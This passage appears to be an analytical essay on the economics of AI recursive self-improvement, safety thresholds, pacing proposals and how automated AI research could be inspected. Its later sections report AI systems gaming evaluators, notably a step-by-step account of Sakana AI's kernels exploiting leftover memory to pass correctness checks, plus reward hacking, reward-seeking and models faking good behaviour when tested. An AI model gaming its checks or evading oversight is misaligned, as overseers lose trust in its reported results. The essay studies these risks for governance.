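A is the level of AI software, for example how much it achieves with a given amount of computing. E is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

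g = δ E^λ / A^β

If research effort stays constant, growth slows as A rises. Keeping growth steady takes more and more researchers, as it usually has in practice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Full automation changes the equation because better software then supplies the effort. If doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

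A^(λ − β)

The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Under full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 30 days and r is 3, the next three take about 19, 12 and 8 days. If r is 0.7, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress can't keep accelerating when r is below 1, but Eth and Davidson point out that software in the second example still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

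### When people still do part of the work

If people must always do a tenth of the research and their number stays the same, Amdahl's law limits the rise in effort to at most tenfold, however good the software gets. Growth jumps at first, then slows as A rises because of β. It returns to its starting rate once A has risen by a factor of 10^r, which is tenfold if r is 1. Algorithms improve about threefold a year on the estimate that Genewein and colleagues use, so a tenfold rise would equal roughly two years of progress at the ordinary pace. That progress could arrive much sooner, but growth would afterwards be slower than before unless the number of people or chips increased.

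A fixed human share therefore prevents lasting acceleration. A shrinking one may not. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research in which the human share keeps falling but never reaches zero. If α is the share that AI can do and L is the number of human researchers, effort can never exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more output on one task makes up for less on another. If σ is 0, no task can replace any other, and the limit is L/(1 − α), as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, halving the human share raises the limit about sixfold.

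Progress then accelerates only if AI takes over tasks quickly enough to keep raising this limit and gets more work out of each chip quickly enough to approach it. If AI becomes more efficient without taking over more tasks, research still has to wait for people to do the rest. Taking over more tasks without becoming more efficient only spreads the same amount of AI labour across more work.

### Current estimates

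When software has been improving at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI models on fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold a year. The equation uses continuous growth rates, which are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI made separate estimates for several fields, mostly using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. The table gives the main published figures, several of them from Tadepalli's comparison.

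| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI software in general (Eth and Davidson) | none given | 1–4 |
| The same, with a fixed stock of chips (Eth and Davidson) | none given | 0.5–2 |
| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

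Most of the ranges include 1, so the evidence does not settle whether full automation would lead to acceleration. The input data are also poor. As Ho and Whitfill explain, counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which came from computer vision. Counting only the staff of AI companies misses academic research.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions for acceleration held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because the data are noisy and describe past development. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

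Cunningham and colleagues studied the current feedback loop, in which AI helps with AI research but people still do much of the work. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising. The loop is probably still too weak to sustain acceleration, but this calculation relies on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers.

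### Computing power and data

The historical figures come from years in which researchers had more computing power every year. If much of the progress depended on that, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on computing. In their simplest model,

research effort = computing^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

If effort grows with the cube root of labour, multiplying labour by eight only doubles effort. Acceleration then requires r/3 to be above 1, and none of the estimates meets this condition. For language models, for example, r is 1.89, so r/3 is 0.63.

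Their model lets labour keep replacing computing, at a worsening rate. Other models set a hard ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With equal weights on labour and computing, the formula is

speedup = (0.5 + 0.5 s^ρ)^(1/ρ)

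where s is the increase in labour and ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = −0.2, the speedup approaches 2⁵ = 32 as s grows. At ρ = −1 the formula becomes Amdahl's law with f = 0.5, and the ceiling is 2. A modest change in ρ thus separates a dramatic speedup from a mild one.

Nobody knows how easily labour can replace computing in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that labour readily replaces computing in its main model, but hardly does so in a version that accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier.

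Eth and Davidson think researchers could work around a shortage of computing. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and AI researchers with plenty of time could plan experiments better and stop unpromising ones early. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. VeLO and Lion are less encouraging examples, because it is harder to know which new design will still be better at a larger scale than to predict how a known design will behave there. Training a new model can also take months, which delays each round of the loop even if r is high.

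In reality the stock of chips is growing fast. Kwa puts the growth at threefold a year, which by the rough estimate above would multiply research input by about 1.6 (3^0.45) each year without any help from AI researchers. Progress could therefore speed up while r stays below 1, but only with continued spending on chips.

Data may also limit the speedup. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement between Tom Davidson and Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI. Davidson expects AI to learn mostly from synthetic data (generated by AI systems) and simulated environments. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check each answer and keep the correct ones for training.

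Reed answers that much of the knowledge needed for AI research has never been written down. This includes knowing how to judge which experiments are worth running, coordinate many projects and operate huge computing clusters. Recording experts at work would take months, and the first attempts would probably fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, reports that such expertise is already scarce. Designing environments that teach models to resist hostile prompts takes skilled attackers, and there are few to hire. Reed's argument is better support for a delay of years than for a permanent barrier, since companies can pay to collect the missing data.

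### Lambert's objection

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that these obstacles will be overcome quickly. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he accepts that AI models are becoming central to their own development, but expects friction to make progress look more linear than exponential. He gives three reasons.

First, agents are good at improving one number at a time, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A lower loss also does not necessarily make a model more useful. Lambert writes that the excitement about AutoML during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, "never translated into changing my job". Second, each added agent helps less than the one before. Copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, and few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day to give them. Third, people will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars'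 worth of computing.

In the growth equation, one-number optimization keeps the automated share below 1, duplicated ideas lower λ, and controlling budgets remains a task for people. These are reasonable grounds for expecting less than a runaway loop, but they do not establish that progress will be linear, because Lambert does not estimate how large the losses are. Genewein and colleagues also note that exponential growth in computing and efficiency might produce only linear growth in new abilities, so the same progress could look linear by one measure and exponential by another.

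The main reply is that the automated share can grow. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Tadepalli, this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the tasks in AI research vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. A human share of 10% would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two, raising Amdahl's limit from 10 to 25 and then to about 63.

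That calculation counts progress from larger training runs as well as better software, and Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth to software. It also treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard, but choosing a research direction may take an afternoon and still be harder for a model than a week of programming. The reply is therefore strong for engineering, where the share has risen, and weaker for the judgement Lambert has in mind. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI asked whether AI can automate AI research and still answered "Not yet".

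Companies have a strong incentive to keep raising the share of AI research that is automated. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One professor predicted that once people were the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means". The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies.

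### What specialised systems would need

None of these equations requires general competence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which improves algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Their condition for accelerating progress in algorithms includes only narrow capability. Specialised systems could therefore sustain an acceleration on their own if four assumptions held.

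For growth to continue without slowing, specialised systems must keep taking over human tasks, because a fixed set of tools leaves humans a fixed share of the work. Something must therefore keep building tools for the remaining tasks, including choosing problems and writing evaluators. Drexler assigns this work to a service that develops other services, but no specialised system has done it.

Some automated systems produce results that make the systems themselves better or cheaper to run. Optimizers that trained one another in 2021 got better at training, but only on familiar tasks. AlphaDev's sorting programs did not make AlphaDev better or cheaper to run.

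**There is plenty left to improve.** A kernel that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can only double. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a system with two necessary parts whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI improves only one of two parts that cost the same at first, overall efficiency can at most double. The result is a "growth spurt" that ends when the neglected part makes up most of the cost. For progress to keep accelerating, specialised systems would have to improve every costly part, and r would have to stay above 1 with the chips available.

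**Cheap tests remain reliable.** Otherwise computing power would set the pace, however many candidates the search could propose.

No system described so far meets all four, and the hardest for a narrow system to meet is the need to keep taking over human tasks. If a group of specialised systems did meet them all, they might at first speed up only progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could plausibly surpass people at optimising algorithms while a lack of data held back its other practical abilities.

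## Whether safety thresholds would notice a specialised research system

Leading AI companies have published thresholds at which automated AI research would call for extra precautions, and the European Union regulates general-purpose models. Most of these rules depend on what a single model can do. A specialised system that sped up AI research would trigger almost none of those rules, so people would have to detect it through its effect on the pace of progress.

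### Company thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets one condition about ability and one about pace, and meeting either crosses the threshold for automated research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw a similar distinction. The OpenAI rows below come from the second version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as still the foundation of its approach. The last row comes from the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

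| Threshold | Test of ability | Test of pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five of the cost | AI capabilities improve twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | none |
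| OpenAI, "Critical" | A model works as a superhuman research scientist | A model produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, machine-learning R&D | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Use of a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate |

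No specialised system described so far would pass a test in the ability column. AlphaChip lays out chips for Google, but it could not replace a research team. OpenAI's wording is the least clear. The critical essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman research scientist" from a system with superhuman skill in a narrow area.

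The pace tests are more promising because they measure the output of the whole research process. Anthropic's test does not depend on how broad the responsible system's abilities are, though OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's tests still tie the speedup to a model.

However, a specialised system could speed up research a great deal without reaching these thresholds. In Anthropic's example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' gains into one, for a combined gain of 9² = 81. If specialised tools doubled the pace of algorithmic progress while computing grew as usual, the combined gain would be 3 × 3² = 27, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81, the tools would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress (3 × 3³). On the same assumptions, algorithms would have to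 improve nine times as fast to meet OpenAI's fivefold test.

Anthropic has also narrowed its test. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the test concerns the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. The July revision added that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue without accelerating. But if specialised tools were making up for, say, a shortage of chips, the test would not detect their effect until the shortage ended. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

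Finding the cause of an acceleration is hard too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, so the pace can nearly double without AI doing much of the research.

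METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is close to the company's own threshold. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance with coding, with substantial uncertainty. If so, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which also requires that progress seem likely to accelerate further.

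Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, so crossing a threshold does not automatically stop its research. It plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for problems, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. OpenAI will not deploy a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" model it also requires safeguards during development, and its framework calls for halting development until it has specified those safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework calls for tighter security and a safety review that covers large-scale internal use.

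Of Anthropic's safeguards, logging would suit a specialised system best, because a log of all critical development would cover an optimizer or a search program. Protecting model weights from theft would matter less for a tool like Celo2, which anyone could retrain in an afternoon.

### How the EU would classify VeLO and Celo2

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under a rough test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious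 incidents and keep it secure.

GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If VeLO's took ten times as many, its total was about 3 × 10²⁴, which is 30 times the 10²³ threshold and about a third of the 10²⁵ threshold. VeLO's chip time also supports a total above 10²³. Its 4,000 TPU-months come to about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, so the chips needed to average only 10 trillion operations a second to pass 10²³. That is less than a tenth of the peak speed of Google's TPU v3, a chip from 2018.

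VeLO still would not count as a general-purpose model, because its output is a set of changes to another network's weights. The guidelines likewise exclude models trained only to play games or model the weather, even if their training used 10²⁴ operations.

Celo2 meets neither criterion. Its training took 4.5 GPU-hours, or 16,200 seconds. Even at 10¹⁵ operations per second, that comes to only 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about one six-thousandth of the threshold. Yet Celo2 trains language models better than VeLO does, so training compute is a poor guide to how useful a specialised research tool is.

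A specialised system that contains a language model is easier to classify. Frontis-MA1 writes text, and the Alibaba model it came from probably took more than 10²³ operations to train, so it would probably count as a general-purpose model. Under the guidelines, though, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In AlphaEvolve, the rules for general-purpose models apply to Gemini but not to the search program around it. The definition also excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, and this exclusion could cover many internal tools.

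Other jurisdictions besides the EU also rely on compute. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that laws around the world largely assume that AI advances through ever larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He points out that companies were already improving models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer. Better harnesses and learning rules would further weaken the assumption that progress depends on larger pretraining.

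### Anthropic's waiting period

In November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways to slow the automation of AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Under this plan, a company would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days.

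Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude before a critical point. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of the proposed legal length.

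Either waiting period would restrict the new model but not older models or specialised tools. AIDE² made its seven accepted rewrites in eight days, using models that were not the strongest available. A company could run the same kind of search during the waiting period and have a better harness ready for the new model by the end.

This objection is not decisive, because the wait is meant to give people time to examine a much stronger model before it starts building its successor. But the wait would do little against a series of gains that came from the surrounding system without a new frontier model.

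### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal limits how capable models become. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, want laboratories to agree on a series of limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a way to measure the steps. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, which in its logarithmic form is the pretraining loss:

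log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would score 0.92, and one that always gave it 50% would score 0.69.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the values that OpenAI released. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Laboratories would agree not to pass a given value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

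VeLO and AlphaTensor have no perplexity, since neither predicts text. But if a learned optimizer or a new architecture made language models better at predicting text, those models' perplexity would fall, so a perplexity limit could still detect the effect. A limit on computing power would miss it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee similarly argues that perplexity is a better basis for pacing than compute, because much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

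Gains made after pretraining are the main gap. Anthropic's chief science officer replied to the proposal on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the next stage of training. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures from his reply:

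| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could adjust its training to worsen the measured loss without making the model worse. The third is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

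Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, at equal perplexity, reasoning models with downloadable weights still improved over time, at 52% of the pace of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly, partly because companies under a limit would put more effort into everything else.

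Specialised systems could contribute to that remaining half. A rule like DiscoRL's, if it worked on language models, would improve the reinforcement-learning stage and leave pretraining loss unchanged. A better harness would also leave that loss unchanged. AIDE² raised Gemini 3 Flash's scores on programming contests without changing its weights, so its perplexity stayed the same.

### Measuring the research process

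Another option is to measure research itself. Kaplan proposes that companies track how much AI speeds up AI research, along with the overall capability of finished models and their ability to evade monitoring. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise thinks that the share of model development done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

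Almost all of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency, but they were split on regulatory "red lines". Of the 20 who gave a clear view on how companies would handle models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was that releasing such a model would help competitors. If companies do keep these models internal, outsiders could not learn about them by testing products.

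A natural measure is the share of work that machines do, which depends on what one counts. Zoph and Le's controller proposed every design in its search, but people had chosen the search space. AlphaEvolve's rule for one kernel was a tiny fraction of Google's code but sped up Gemini's training. Counting lines of code or experiments would overstate the controller's contribution and understate AlphaEvolve's.

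Companies could also record how much computing power their automated experiments use. This should take fairly little extra work, since a data center already has to track its jobs. These records would have flagged VeLO but not Celo2. They would also reveal large searches before they produce results, which a test of pace cannot do.

The pace of algorithmic gains is the most comprehensive measure. It tracks how much computing power developers need to reach a fixed level of performance, so it includes gains from any source. Measuring it would also reduce the uncertainty in forecasts like Tadepalli's.

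Getting this measure right takes a lot of compute, because comparing this year's methods with last year's means training models with both, tuning each properly and doing so at a realistic size. The advantage of a new optimizer often shrinks as models grow, so a test on small models could greatly overstate a gain. Finding out whether an automated system caused the gain would require further research runs, probably many, with and without the system, as with the ignition test for AIDE².

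Secrecy is harder to overcome than cost, because the most informative figures are also useful to rivals. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing perplexity values gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful because it might help other companies develop similar techniques. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and concluded that measurement good enough for governance was the field's most neglected area. They also concluded that outsiders can observe the leading laboratories' practice only through what those laboratories publish.

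Confidential access would avoid some of this problem. Amodei has proposed evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to use them. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers also receive a nearly complete version of a risk report, but this is guaranteed only if both the model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. By contrast, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside organisations had tested its biological and cyber capabilities but none had assessed self-improvement, according to the essay criticising OpenAI's red line.

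Anthropic's policy allows for adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. The amount of computing that automated experiments use would be a reasonable candidate, provided the total counted computing used by searches and optimizers as well as by language models.

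## What can be inspected in a search-driven research process

An inspector with access to an AI company's research could examine the evaluator, the log of candidates, the finished product and the reasoning behind each proposal. What the inspector could learn from each depends on the kind of system doing the research.

| | Specialised search, such as the one that found Lion | General research agent, such as AIDE² |
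|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind proposals | none | written plans and explanations, which can be wrong |
| Evaluator | a program that computes a score | the same, sometimes with a language model as judge |
| Log of candidates | short entries, often millions of them | fewer entries, each with a lot of code and text |
| Finished product | a formula, a program or a network | usually a long program |

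### The case for specialised search

A specialised search has no model of the people who oversee it. The multiplication problems that AlphaTensor receives contain no information about people or tests, so it cannot behave differently when someone is watching. General models can detect when they are being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests that rely on observing behaviour, and warns that future models might use such awareness to fake good behaviour during training or to get around oversight inside a company.

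A specialised search also has an explicit objective and few possible actions. AlphaTensor can make moves in its multiplication game, but it cannot send a message or edit the program that scores it. AIDE² had more freedom, which let it repair a broken scoring script. A system that can repair its scoring script could probably also change it to inflate its own score.

These limits apply to the search, not to what it produces. The search that found the Lion optimizer could only combine 45 mathematical functions, but Lion can train large language models. An inspector who knew the search was harmless would still have to find out what Lion does to those models.

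Changes are harder to inspect when a search leaves no written reasoning. The search behind Lion left no explanation for its unnecessary arcsine, so people had to test whether the arcsine mattered. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports that AIDE² described its repair as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode", so an inspector could look up the failure and check whether the change was as narrow as described. But the stated purpose of a change can mislead, as with AIDE₈₅'s rule against lucky scores, which never changed a choice.

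### How Sakana AI's CUDA engineer beat its evaluator

A search keeps any candidate that scores well, even if the score is due to a mistake in the evaluator. The best-documented case is Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, from February 2025. Language models rewrote PyTorch operations as kernels for NVIDIA's chips, and an evolutionary search kept the fastest ones that passed a correctness test. The company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the originals (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

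Outsiders who tested the published kernels could not confirm the speedups, and a Twitter user helped to identify the reason. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologised and said it had made the evaluator more robust. Its developers had missed this exploit even though they already knew of the danger, having caught the system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and discarded those scores.

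Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana AI had used, lists memory reuse among the common tricks. It can work like this:

1. The evaluator runs the original operation, which writes the correct answer to memory.
2. The program releases that memory, but the numbers stay there until something overwrites them.
3. The new kernel requests space for its own answer and receives the same piece of memory.
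4. The kernel does nothing. The evaluator finds the old answer, marks it correct and records a very short running time.

Other tricks exploit badly designed tasks. If the evaluator accepts errors of up to 0.00001 and the correct answers to a task are all smaller than that, a kernel that always returns zero will pass. Sakana AI's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports that a newer version of the system averaged a speedup of 3.13x on 200 tasks, but only 1.49x once the tasks with such flaws were left out. Some of the kernels that exploited such flaws had appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast as the originals.

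General-purpose models wrote these kernels, so the case does not show that a specialised search is especially prone to cheating. But a program can exploit an evaluator without any understanding. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a boat-racing program that spun in circles for a high score with no concept of what was rewarding it. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that leading general models also exploited evaluators, on realistic programming tasks that were not designed to elicit cheating.

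A general model can recognise that a trick defeats the purpose of a test, and then either fix the test, as AIDE² did, or use the trick. A specialised search has no information about what the test is for, so people must find every flaw.

The log of candidates was useful in this case because Sakana AI had published about 30,000 kernels. A team used them a year later in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). For each of 59 problems, the team took the fastest kernel that Sakana AI had recorded as correct and checked it for cheating. If it failed, the team checked the next fastest, until one passed or none were left. If Sakana AI had published only the winning kernels, the team could have rejected those that failed but would have had no others to replace them with.

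### Three degrees of readability

Lion is the easiest of the discovered methods to inspect. Its rule takes three short equations, and anyone who knows basic algebra can work out which way a weight will move and how far.

AIDE₈₅ is harder to understand, even though a programmer can read any line of its code. Srikanth and colleagues call their discovered agents "complex and difficult to interpret", and do not know which components improve performance and which are left over from earlier rewrites. To find out, they would have to remove components and grade the agent again, and random variation between runs would hide small effects.

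DiscoRL is the hardest to inspect because its learning rule exists only as the weights of a network. Goldie and colleagues explain why such a network is difficult to translate into a formula. The Learned Policy Gradient, DiscoRL's predecessor, takes 19 inputs at each step, and its output also depends on earlier steps. A formula covering just 20 steps would need 19 × 20 = 380 variables, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length.

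The same researchers compared several ways of discovering learning rules. They judged rules stored as networks the least readable, but also the best at handling many inputs and long training runs. They judged rules proposed by a language model the most readable, partly because the model explained each one in plain text. If the pattern holds, a company that chose learning rules only by performance would often end up with ones nobody can read.

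Even when inspectors can read a rule, they may not be able to predict its effects. Lion's equations describe how training changes each weight, but an inspector could not use them to predict whether a language model trained with Lion would be more or less honest than one trained with AdamW.

### Traits that the evaluator does not measure

Suppose a search compares two training methods. Models trained with method A solve 71% of test problems, and models trained with method B solve 72% but are more likely to deceive their users. If the evaluator counts only solved problems, the search will select B, and its log will contain no information about deception.

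This can happen without any flaw in the score, because training can strengthen a trait that merely accompanies success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses such changes with the Price equation, from evolutionary biology. If the trait itself does not change within any one kind of answer, the equation reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the factor by which training changes the answer's frequency, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when w and z tend to be high together. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user (z = 1) and half do not (z = 0). If training multiplies the frequency of flattering answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8, the average of w is 1 and the covariance is 0.1, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60%.

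The paper tested the idea on a very small model whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait became more common if it tended to accompany good actions and rarer if it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that no action showed could not spread. This suggests that an inspector should look for unwanted traits before training begins, while they are still rare.

One trait that might spread in this way is reward-seeking, working out what would earn a high reward and then doing it. Meinke distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model might consider rigging a programming test, reason that the grader would probably notice, and write honest code instead. It behaves as the developers intended, but it would cheat if it expected not to be caught. An evaluator that checks only the code cannot detect this.

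*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common in reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Varied training can favor reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, over tricks that work in only one environment. In a simplified example with 1,000 practice problems, if all of them come from one environment, a trick that works only there can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the problems include 10 from each of 100 environments, each such trick has only 10 chances to earn a reward, while reward-seeking could pay off on all 1,000. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could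 come to dominate even when it was very rare at the start, provided the training was varied enough.

The prediction matters for automated research because varied training often also makes models more capable. A search that chose training environments by capability alone might therefore favor varied ones, and so also select for reward-seeking. Nobody appears to have documented a case of this.

The evidence that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model,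 and did not find it. This small project on a different model doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the effect depends on how developers train a model.

Unmeasured traits can also improve. AIDE² selected agents only for their grades, yet the later agents did less reward hacking.

### More candidates than people can read

People cannot review everything that an automated search produces. Reading Sakana AI's 30,000 kernels at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. AutoML-Zero could search through that many programs in a few seconds on a single processor core.

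Reviewing only the accepted changes is much easier than reviewing the whole log. AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites, few enough for one engineer to study. But a reviewer who skips the rejected candidates may miss evidence that the search keeps finding the same flaw in its evaluator.

Engineers can fix some mistakes by waiting for faults to appear and then reversing the change that caused them. But a training method that makes a model slightly less honest may cause no visible fault.

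Language models can do some of the checking. Lange and colleagues built three automatic reviewers that look for different kinds of error in kernels, and these judged 73% to 82% of test kernels correctly. That is accurate enough to avoid wasting time on broken kernels, but not to replace human review. If 50 of 1,000 kernels are faulty and a reviewer is right 80% of the time about both good and bad kernels, it will catch 40 of the faulty ones, miss 10 and wrongly flag 190 good ones. A person would then have 230 kernels to check, fewer than one in five of them faulty.

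### Tests that could go into the evaluator

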